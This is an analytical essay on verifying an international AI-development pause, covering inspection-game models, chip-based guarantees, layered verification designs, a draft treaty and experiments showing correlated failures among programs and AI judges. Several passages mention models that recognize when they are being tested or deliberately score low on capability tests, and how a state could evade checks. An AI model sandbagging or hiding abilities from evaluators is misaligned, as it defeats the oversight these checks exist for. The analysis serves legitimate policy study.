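Inspection games of this kind take the inspector's budget as given. In a treaty between rivals, the parties must agree to pay for inspections, and they may decide that racing is cheaper. Gan adds that decision in his November 2026 working paper. He chose the inputs for illustration and says he has no evidence for the values he assigns to survival and control, so the dates below show how the model behaves and do not predict how long a treaty would last.

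The model has a leader and a follower, which can stand for countries A and B. B is six months behind A. If A stopped, B would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from picking up A's methods, and it has fewer left to pick up as the gap closes. Both countries agree to pause for 36 months, and at each review they decide whether to continue the pause.

Each country has four possible payoffs:

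- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 if it breaks out, meaning that it secretly advances, and the rival does not respond
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the rival advances

Gan calculates the payoffs from assumed values for survival (1) and control of the technology (4), along with development and delay costs and the chance of catastrophe, which is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. If both pause, for example, each expects half the control, so its payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 instead of the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

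Monitoring changes B's expected payoff from cheating. If A discovers B's breakout in time, A restarts its own program and B gets 1.0. Otherwise, B gets 3.2. Cheating is unattractive when its expected payoff is no more than the 2.5 B gets from complying. Since B could gain 0.7 or lose 1.5 relative to compliance, the detection probability must be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent, in the simple inspection game, which is the same answer as Gan's.

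The required detection probability sets the lower bound on monitoring. Gan measures monitoring by m, the rate per month at which it would expose an ongoing breakout. If A has w months in which a response would still help, the detection probability is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach the required 32 percent within 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032. At that rate, an inspectorate would take 31 months on average to find a breakout.

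Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating (2.5 instead of 1.0), and monitoring reduces that gain by 27 × m. Neither will accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056, so this is the upper bound. An agreement is possible only if the lower bound does not exceed the upper one. Even then it is not guaranteed, because racing is still each side's best reply if it expects the other to race.

At the start of the pause, there is a gap between the bounds. It shrinks because installed compute doubles every six months, which cuts B's catch-up time to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The bounds meet when that time reaches 6.9 months, in month 18.9. By month 24, A could still deter B, but the monitoring required would leave each country with only 0.7, less than it expects from a race, so both would reject the monitoring.

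The date depends heavily on the price of monitoring and on how quickly a country can restart after an alarm:

| Monitoring cost | Immediate restart | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Baseline | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | Never starts | Never starts | Never starts |

In the half-price case with an immediate restart, the game no longer applies from month 31.8 onward, because the pause would end before B could catch up. Cooperation does not break down at that point.

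An agreement is harder to start when the rival has more compute. If B had as much compute as A but were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start unless the price fell from its baseline, though halving it would be enough.

### A weak layer can be enough

Imperfect checks can deter B even if they would miss most violations. At the 32 percent threshold, B complies because cheating is slightly worse for it than complying. If B cheated anyway, perhaps because a new government valued winning more highly, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. Clean reports would also be weak evidence of compliance, so A's confidence has to rest mostly on its beliefs about B's incentives.

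In this example, holding a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence requires and cost more than three times what either country would accept. The most monitoring they would pay for at the start gives a detection probability of about 49 percent.

Gan treats monitoring as a single quantity, with no separate routes or layers, but his payoffs can be applied to the three routes with detection chances of 60, 40 and 30 percent. If B cheats in the warehouse, its expected payoff is 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 3.2 = 2.54, just above the 2.5 it gets for complying, so it would cheat. Raising the chance of detection by two or three percentage points would stop it. So would adding a cost of 0.1 for building the site secretly, which A might impose by tracking new chips, without getting better at finding buildings.

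The same payoffs show how redundant layers could undermine an agreement. After accounting for the monitoring needed at the start, each country's payoff is 0.64 higher than in a race, but by month 18 that surplus falls to 0.04. If an additional layer reduced each side's payoff by 0.1 and added no deterrence or other benefit, the agreement would still be better than a race at the start but worse by month 18. This is a sharper version of the worry that extra obligations make bargaining harder.

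Some obligations add other benefits. Gan considers a clause under which both countries do equal amounts of safety research during the pause. The clause makes cooperation less dangerous and therefore more valuable, which reduces the temptation to break out and raises the monitoring cost each side will accept. In the example, the last workable review moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Verifying the clause adds to the cost of monitoring, and the gain disappears if that cost rises by more than 27 percent.

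Detection above the threshold may also be justified, because A does not know B's payoffs. If B valued an unanswered breakout at 4.0 instead of 3.2, deterrence would require 50 percent detection, more than either country would pay for at the baseline price. Gan leaves out false alarms and private intelligence, which could make cooperation harder, and repeated renewal, which could make it easier. He also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is decisive in itself. In his calibration, a follower that broke out at the start would overtake the leader, but the leader would still reach the final milestone first after the pause ended.

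### Chips that enforce the rules

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a related condition from a hardware proposal. Each AI chip would carry a secure processor that could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used, or block uses that broke agreed rules. They ask when two powers would stick to an agreement built on such chips. If cooperation is worth 1, V is the value of winning an AI race, P is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe and W is the chance that the first to cheat wins, the agreement is stable when

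V × (1 − P) × W < 1

With V at 1.5 and P at 10 percent, W has to be below 74 percent. Quick detection keeps W close to 50 percent, because the other side can respond before the cheater has built much of a lead. Aarne and Petrie think their system could plausibly detect cheating that quickly, but they have not measured this. The limit on W is sensitive to V, falling to 56 percent when V is 2 and P is the same.

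If P is high enough, cheating is never worthwhile, however likely the cheater is to win. The paper gives this threshold as 1/V, but its own inequality implies 1 − 1/V. The difference is large when winning is very attractive. At V = 3, for example, P would have to exceed 67 percent, not 33 percent.

This condition has no term for the cost of monitoring, so a further check can only help. Gan's model also has an upper bound, so a further check can also make the agreement fail. The two models also differ on how danger affects deterrence. For Aarne and Petrie, a more dangerous race makes cheating less attractive, and they assume that the other side abandons the agreement as soon as it detects a violation. Gan questions whether it would. When he replaces his milder risks with those of the scenario behind his model, in which racing from the start carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the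 leader would rather keep waiting than join a race. Its threat to race is then not credible, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and at the baseline monitoring cost, cooperation can hold only from then until month 10.4.

Aarne and Petrie also give a reason why a stronger layer might make an agreement less stable. If chips only report violations, a state that learns of one can respond quickly with its own unrestricted computing power, although the resulting race could be sudden and dangerous. If chips block violations, cheating is harder, but a state that found a flaw in the software could free its own chips while its rival's stayed locked, which would raise the first cheater's chance of winning.

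### The cost in secrets

The price of monitoring in Gan's model covers resources such as staff and equipment. It leaves out the security risk that Coe and Vaynman emphasize, that inspectors may see weaknesses their government could exploit in a later crisis. According to the summary of their argument in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the problem is worst when a state cannot learn enough from outside and must send inspectors into places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side.

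AI data centers fit that description fairly well. They are large and visible, like missile silos, but the same cluster may run a chatbot, train a laboratory's next model and do work for an intelligence agency. Daley points out that a monitor confirming the size of a training run might ask for chip inventories, utilization, network traffic and details of the workload. The monitor could also learn from these how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

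If each unit of monitoring exposed secrets that a country valued as highly as the money it spent, the burden of monitoring in Gan's example would double and the agreement would never start. Nobody has estimated the real ratio of lost secrecy to spending, and it would differ between checks. A power meter outside a building reveals less than an engineer's access to the training code, so two checks with the same detection probability could have very different effects on the agreement.

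In an August 2026 article in *War on the Rocks*, Daley goes further and argues that improving one part of AI verification can worsen another. He considers a US-Chinese agreement to declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. Better analysis helps one country (A) spot the other's (B's) undeclared runs, but it also lets A infer more from innocuous data, for example by matching chip records with satellite images and hiring data. B foresees this and shares less, which leaves A less certain that B is complying. Skeptics in A's capital then use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, much as opponents of a nuclear test ban did around 1963. Stricter checks require more access, which renews B's fear of revealing too much.

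In a layered agreement, three reports that are harmless separately may together reveal when a laboratory plans to release its next model. Each added layer could therefore expose more secret information than it would alone. But Daley argues by analogy with nuclear and biological arms control and does not measure how much any AI check would reveal. A new layer could also reduce exposure if it replaced a more intrusive one.

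The obvious reply is to design checks that reveal only whether a party complied. A chip could produce a cryptographic proof that a training run stayed below the cap, without disclosing the data, code or model. Daley calls the broader requirement "filterability": inspectors should be technically unable to extract more than the compliance result, and the inspected state should be able to confirm what they collected, kept and passed on. He also wants testers to look for leaks from repeated queries and from combining the results with other data.

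Researchers have so far shown this only on a small scale. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but says it does not establish filterability for a whole regime facing a hostile state. Aarne and Petrie expect that existing tamper protection may not be good enough for high-stakes international use, and physical defenses are harder to prove sound than software. They suggest that rival blocs could design a new secure enclosure together, or nest one bloc's enclosure inside another's. Even a perfect filter would cover only the data that passed through it. B would still have to consider what A's intelligence agencies could work out by combining a truthful "yes, this run was below the cap" with what they already knew.

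## Design studies of proposed AI agreements

The game models take a detection probability as given, but someone has to design the checks that would produce it. Several groups have drafted agreements or worked out how inspectors might verify one. These designs can show which routes an agreement leaves open, but because nobody has operated one, they can't show how often a check would catch a state determined to cheat.

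### Six layers of verification

The most detailed of these studies is a RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues, which was not formally peer reviewed. They checked their findings in 18 interviews with specialists in computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations, who pointed out possible errors or answered narrow technical questions. The interviews make gross mistakes less likely, but they do not measure how well the proposals would work.

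Their framework, adapted from one the IAEA uses, turns the four claims that inspectors must prove, from accurate declarations to the absence of large hidden clusters, into subgoals. Each layer covers all four with similar mechanisms. The six layers are:

- **Security features in AI chips.** A chip starts only with approved software, and that software makes it sign a certificate showing which code and data produced a given model.
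- **Network taps.** Devices copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips, and inspectors compare it with what the declared work should have produced.
- **Analog sensors.** Meters record power use or heat. Inspectors rerun parts of the declared work on their own computers and check whether it accounts for everything the chips did.
- **Whistleblower programs.** Employees can report violations in confidence, perhaps for a reward.
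- **Interviews.** Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies.
- **National intelligence.** States use their own spies, intercepts and cyber operations, with or without the other side's cooperation.

Baker and colleagues call these layers "largely independent". They have a good case when the layers differ in kind, since a flaw in a chip's security features does not stop a power meter from working. Some layers also protect others. To sabotage the chips, B would need people to find a vulnerability or alter a design, and any of them might talk. One interviewee with hardware manufacturing experience said that many people in a company would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design.

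The claim is weaker for layers of the same kind. A small, carefully vetted team would weaken whistleblower programs, interviews and human intelligence sources alike. Such a team would be unusual today. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But they expect these numbers to fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

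The technical layers have shared weaknesses too. Network taps and analog sensors both need secure computers to analyze what they collect, and all three technical layers need hardware that neither side has secretly altered. Baker and colleagues suggest that shared solutions may help. Sharing them would save money, but if every layer used the same secure component, a flaw in it would be a common-cause failure.

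The layers are least independent for hidden clusters. The on-chip layer would make chips refuse to run forbidden work, but inspectors would first have to find the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters, by other means. Baker and colleagues therefore describe this mechanism as only partly redundant with the rest. The off-chip layers would track each chip from the factory to its destruction, or lock whole servers instead of individual chips. Neither would help much with chips that B bought and hid before the treaty began, although inspectors might trace some of them from old records. For those chips, A would rely mainly on the three personnel layers, which share a weakness.

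Baker and colleagues list another 15 mechanisms, such as satellite images and financial audits, that they consider too limited or too easy to evade to form a layer. Evading one mechanism can still expose a violator to another. For example, a violator that built a data center underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to do this, and someone there could report it.

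They also warn that the on-chip and off-chip layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until research advances substantially. Hardware security has a mixed record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Fixing a flaw in a chip's design can require replacing the chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The personnel layers need far less preparation, so a treaty signed soon would depend heavily on them.

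### A draft that limits training and research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go further and draft a treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, under a council initially made up of the United States and China. They describe its numerical limits as best guesses.

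The draft treats training runs differently according to size:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Developers in the middle band would have to submit their code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. The treaty's technical body could pause a training run if the model showed worrying abilities.

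A second obligation would require each state to move every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days. Inspectors there could use cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that, under favorable conditions, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A banned training run that stayed below the chip limit would therefore be very slow, even if no inspector monitored it.

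The same arithmetic shows a gap in the rule on older models. At that speed, 16 chips would reach the limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. Someone could download a powerful model released before the treaty and modify it past that limit on hardware that inspectors do not monitor. This would break the treaty, but chip checks would not detect it.

The third obligation restricts research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, along with research on better AI chips and on methods of spreading training across many small sites. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP could match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today, without needing approval. The draft adds this obligation to protect the limit on FLOP from proxy drift, which would otherwise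 take away much of the limit's value within a few years.

Inspectors can use the training rules to check the research rules. If they read the code for a run in the middle band and find an unfamiliar method, they have evidence that someone did forbidden research. The multiplication formula alone would not show this link between the two obligations.

But the restriction would be very difficult politically. Scher and colleagues concede that limiting research is controversial and usually a bad idea. Each state would have to stop some of its scientists from researching, teaching or publishing on certain topics, and a technical body would have to distinguish general-purpose AI from permitted applications such as medical diagnosis. Difficult bargaining is therefore a greater worry here than it is for another power meter.

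The draft does less to restrict the use of AI. Existing models could continue to run. Scher and colleagues warn that if developers train a dangerous model before a treaty takes effect, governments would need more invasive controls. They find it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. The draft also allows checks to be less intrusive at sensitive sites, such as military data centers, to make the agreement more acceptable. Inspectors would still have to confirm that these sites complied, but B might reasonably see them as the best declared sites for cheating.

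### Twenty-eight ways to check on research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how anyone would enforce the third obligation. It catalogs 28 mechanisms. Eight target covert projects and include whistleblowers, search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to declared high-risk organizations, where an AI might review code or full-time auditors might watch the work. Five concern the use of declared chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. Scher says five of the 28, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not verification in the usual sense.

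Seventeen of the 28 apply to organizations or chips that inspectors already know about. Scher calls secret data centers the most difficult challenge and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are the most likely ways to find covert projects.

Research is especially hard to police through chips because much of it needs few chips. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half came from work that used less computing capacity than 8 H100s. The draft treaty lets anyone keep twice that capacity without monitoring. A chip limit low enough to catch this work would cover many small users.

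Covert researchers would still want to test their best ideas on a large cluster, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones. If inspectors monitored nearly all large clusters, they could review the training code for undeclared methods. This would make it harder to turn discoveries from small experiments into a powerful model. The review would fail if the covert team also had a large hidden cluster.

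Evaluations could also provide evidence of violations. If the treaty has frozen both training compute and research, new models should not become much more capable. An unexplained improvement would suggest that one of the restrictions had failed, even if the model itself was not dangerous. Evaluations can therefore help check compliance with the compute and research obligations, as well as the evaluation duty. Scher regards such an improvement only as grounds for investigation, because nobody can predict well how capable a model should be, and some models recognize when they are being tested. Inspectors also need access to the model, so evaluations cannot expose an entirely secret project.

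The balance between these checks would change if AI systems did most AI research. At present, a covert project needs both chips and experts. Scher thinks it is reasonable to estimate that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and inspectors could interview many of them. If capable models could do the work, a project would need mainly chips, and copies of a model are harder to find than people. States might accept intensive monitoring of AI systems more easily than of human researchers, but this would help only with systems running on chips they could monitor.

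### Eight proposals and one missing fallback

Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they compared concentrate on monitored facilities. If each type of measure is counted once for every proposal that includes it, their tables show a total of 56 for those facilities, 34 for steering new chips into them and 30 for finding hidden capacity. Part of the gap arises because they divide the first group into 15 types and the last into only eight. The average proposal includes just under half of the types in each of those two groups.

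The proposals differ more clearly on finding hidden capacity. Two of the eight proposals, one by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues and the other by Anthony Aguirre, have no entry in this category, while Scher and colleagues' draft has six of the category's eight types. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has five: satellites, aircraft, power monitoring, whistleblowers and human intelligence. It also has nine of the 15 types for monitored facilities, but only three of the 11 for new chips. Baker and colleagues cite the same report on physically isolating volunteer auditors so that they could examine sensitive work while limiting what they could pass on.

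These counts show which measures the proposals mention, but not how well those measures would work. A satellite program and a vague promise to protect whistleblowers each count as one entry.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first because the other two tasks have a fallback, a reason that does not depend on the counts. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored data center is doing, its operator can cut the power. If governments cannot track new chips, they can stop production at the few factories that make them. Both measures would be very expensive, but they would work. A hidden cluster cannot be switched off until someone finds it, and Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents is far below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think searchers could find most facilities.

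Even the fallbacks need the cooperation of the state in question. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the measures are carried out properly, and leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. If B's police register the chips and its officials control the power supply, B could refuse to switch off a cluster. A would at least know about the refusal, unlike a hidden warehouse.

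The similarity of the proposals is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it partly reflects one group's repeated judgment. Aaron Scher is an author of three of the eight, including the Oxford Martin report, and Koopmanschap is an author of one. Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford Martin report and Baker and colleagues' study. No one has shown in practice that the controls in Scher and colleagues' draft are technically sufficient for monitored facilities, although Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as such.

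### Five routes through the imagined agreement

These designs let us list the checks on each route in the imagined treaty between A and B. The last column counts the kinds of checks that could fail for different reasons. This count is a judgment about coverage and does not estimate how likely any check is to succeed.

| B's route | Compute checks | Evaluation checks | Use checks | Personnel checks | Independent cover |
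|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cluster | Tracking of new chips, searches for old ones | None, without a declared model | None until the model causes visible harm | Whistleblowers, intelligence | Two for new chips, often only one for old chips |
| False declaration of a large run | Sensors, network taps, reruns | Possible clue if the model is too capable | None | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | At least two |
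| Training below the threshold | None | Tests before release, unless only large runs require them | Log audits, if B puts the model to a banned use | Useful mainly if the treaty restricts research | Two if every released model is tested, otherwise one |
| Dangerous model that passes its tests | None, if the run was legal | Failed, and a repeat may fail too | Log audits | Useful only if someone knows of the danger | Often one |
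| Misuse of an approved model | Little, because sensors cannot show the purpose | None, because the model has passed | Log audits at declared sites | Whistleblowers, intelligence | Two at declared sites, one weak check elsewhere |

The false declaration is the only route with solid overlap. The designs also describe its checks in the most technical detail.

Personnel checks appear in every row, though in two rows they work only under certain conditions. They are good candidates for extra funding because improving them could raise the chance of detection on several routes at once. But relying on them also gives those routes a shared vulnerability, since a government that can keep a small team loyal in a hidden warehouse can probably do the same when it misuses an approved model.

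If a dangerous model passes its developer's tests, repeating the evaluation may add little, because an inspectorate that uses the same tests will probably miss the same ability. A second laboratory with different tests would provide more independent evidence. Personnel checks help if the developer knows about the ability and conceals it, but if nobody knows, a whistleblower has nothing to report. A would then have to rely on signs that appear only once people start using the model.

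Misuse is also harder to detect than one would expect from the number of checks. Power measurements may distinguish training a model from running one, but Baker and colleagues consider them too coarse to show whether a use is permitted. If B copies an approved model onto a few undeclared chips, log audits will not cover its use there. Few people need to know about the copy, so personnel checks also become unreliable. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the model's files encrypted so that only monitored chips can decrypt them. This would block misuse on undeclared chips before it began, but it depends on hardware security that does not yet exist.

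### When one threshold controls several duties

The entry for training below the threshold depends on what triggers the evaluation duty. Regulators may not want to test every small model, so an agreement can require evaluations only for training runs above a certain amount of compute. The evaluations then miss the same training runs that the threshold misses. This is called *trigger dependence*, because one check operates only if another measurement has first found something to examine.

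In Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, the compute used to train a model determines which obligations apply. The draft provides for evaluations of models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, while smaller runs need no oversight. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to set limits by capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Compute is a sensible trigger because it is known in advance and fairly easy to count, but an efficient model can stay below the threshold and avoid both the approval process and the tests.

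A false declaration can defeat both checks as well. Suppose B carries out a large run in a declared data center and reports it as too small to require an evaluation. Compute checks have a 60 percent chance of exposing the lie, and an evaluation would have a 40 percent chance of exposing the dangerous model. If the evaluation takes place whatever B reports, and the two checks are independent, the combined detection probability is 76 percent. If the reported compute determines whether the evaluation takes place, the combined probability is only 60 percent, because no one evaluates the model when the compute checks miss the lie.

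If a trigger applies to a dangerous model with probability t, and the test then exposes it with probability d, the evaluation detects the model with probability t × d. For an efficient model that B has deliberately kept under the threshold, t is zero, so a better test would not make detection more likely.

One alternative is to require tests before every release, as the imagined agreement does, though this misses models that B keeps for its own military. A treaty could extend the requirement to models used internally, but inspectors would then have to find out that those models existed.

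Other designs use more than one trigger. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring evaluations at regular intervals of training compute or of scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. If reaching either level were enough to trigger a full evaluation, an unusually capable small model would still need one. Koopmanschap and Barten note that another of the eight proposals, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, ties one of its licenses to changes that increase a model's capabilities, however much compute they use. This would help with models that B improves after the original training, as in the ten-week example.

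One problem with a capability trigger is that someone has to measure a model's ability before deciding whether to measure it more thoroughly. Inspectors could give every declared model a short test and reserve the full test for high scorers. If the short test caught 70 percent of dangerous models and the full test exposed 40 percent of those, together they would expose 28 percent of dangerous models. That is less than the full test alone would achieve, but much better than zero. However, a model that can hide its ability from the short test may also be able to hide it from the full one.

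Scher suggests that inspectors could also review the training code for every run on monitored clusters, not only runs above a threshold. B would then gain nothing by understating a run's size or splitting it into pieces, because review would depend on where the run took place. Inspectors would have to examine far more ordinary work, which would reveal more about it, so Scher wants automated tools to do most of the reading. Small runs on unmonitored chips would remain outside the system.

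Another design bases the decision on two different measurements. In Scher's example, a rule against models that can automate AI research would require developers to keep computer code below 5 percent of the training data and the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. A model that deliberately did badly on the tests might still fail the data check. But inspectors cannot yet reliably verify training data, and testers cannot yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

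Governments can also lower the threshold as methods improve. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the head of the technical body change it immediately in an emergency, for 30 days, after which the change would need the council's approval. Acting quickly shortens the period in which efficient models escape attention, but someone first has to notice that smaller training runs have become dangerous. Evaluations limited to the monitored band would give only indirect warning of what developers were achieving below it. Regular tests on a random sample of smaller models would give more direct evidence, at least for those their developers had declared.

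## Experiments on evaluations and independent checks

Nobody has measured whether the checks in an AI treaty would fail independently, as the multiplication formula requires. The nearest experiments come from software engineering, where researchers compared programs that different people had written for the same task, and from recent work on AI models that grade answers. Other experiments on the evaluation duty examine whether outsiders can test a secret model and whether its score is a useful measure of the danger.

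### Twenty-seven programs for one task

An aircraft maker worried about software errors can have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and use the majority output. Engineers call this N-version programming. If each version fails rarely and the failures are independent, two versions will almost never fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified missile-defense system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests.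 Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 127 shared failures, a tenth of the actual number.

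Students who worked separately still made the same mistakes. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle, and forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. The version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions. Two inspection agencies with separate staff could also make the same mistakes if both had learned from the same manuals.

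Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the student programmers had worked casually, that 200 entry tests were too few, and that a more disciplined method would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered around 1990, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The UCLA study that supposedly contradicted them had counted identical faults and not tested statistically for independence. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had run 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 simulated inputs. It used a method close to the one the critics preferred, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

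Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called fault correlation a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, and Lyu had been among the original critics. Knight and Leveson had studied one small program, and they concluded that voting might be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it was useless.

Their figures support that modest reading. An average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on about 40. Voting clearly helped, but if the failures had been independent, the groups of three would have failed on only about one input in a million. Anyone who relied on the multiplication formula would therefore have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of roughly 40.

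In their reply, Knight and Leveson also reported that programs could fail on the same input because of faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code. Treaty negotiators could therefore be wrong to assume that two checks are independent because they have different flaws. Suppose B builds an underground data center with its own generator. A's satellite analysts miss it because it is underground, and A's auditors miss it because it buys no electricity.

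### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
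| Programs in the experiment | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, per million | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected with independent failures | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures per million, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different programming language often made no difference, as 81 of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

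Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures by two thirds, mostly by outvoting one very bad program. That program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group of three failed on 419. But when two programs in a group shared the circle mistake, their wrong answer won the vote. At the 95th percentile, a group of three did hardly better than a single program, with 419 failures against 429.

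### AI models that check other models

These results apply more directly to a treaty if AI systems do some of the inspecting. Scher proposes that automated tools read most of the training code on monitored clusters, and an inspectorate might also use language models to review declarations and usage logs. If one model makes too many mistakes, the obvious remedy is to ask several and trust the answers they agree on.

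*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that their mistakes overlap heavily. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

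Kim and colleagues also had one model grade the others. The grader overrated models weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same ones. If A audited B's records with a model that shared the blind spots of the model B used to prepare them, A would probably approve B's errors.

Correlation has a simple effect on the value of a panel. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is roughly

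n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models' tasks included judging whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The average correlation on the main dataset was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

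When all nine models agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time. The panel did no better than its best member on that dataset, within the margin of error, and did worse on two others. Kohli tested whether the shortfall came from ambiguous sentences on which people also disagree, and found that difficulty explained only about 7 percent of it on the main dataset, and somewhat more with finer categories.

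Newer and better models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, although three different companies built them.

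Hossain and colleagues found that leading models and small open-weight models, which anyone can download, had few errors in common. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised it from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models. An inspectorate that chose its checkers only for their independence could therefore make worse decisions.

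### From programs to inspectors and sensors

None of these experiments included a human inspector, a power meter or a network tap. The programs all solved the same problem, and the models all answered the same questions. A meter and an interviewer do different jobs, so their failures may well be closer to independent than those of two programs. No experiment has confirmed this, and the underground data center shows how it could be false.

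The ratios do not carry over either. Joint failures can be ten times as common as they would be under independence only if each check rarely fails on its own. If a compute check misses 40 percent of violations and an evaluation misses 60 percent, both would miss 24 percent if their failures were independent. The most they can both miss is 40 percent, about 1.7 times as many. Dependence increases joint failures by a smaller factor when checks are this weak, because they provide little protection even when independent.

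In another respect, the experiments make independent checks look too reliable. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, so an average group of three programs failed on only about 40 in a million. A state that knew one of those inputs could use it every time. As with the common-cause failures in the probability models, A has to worry about the cases B can find or arrange, not the average.

### Was the tested model the one deployed?

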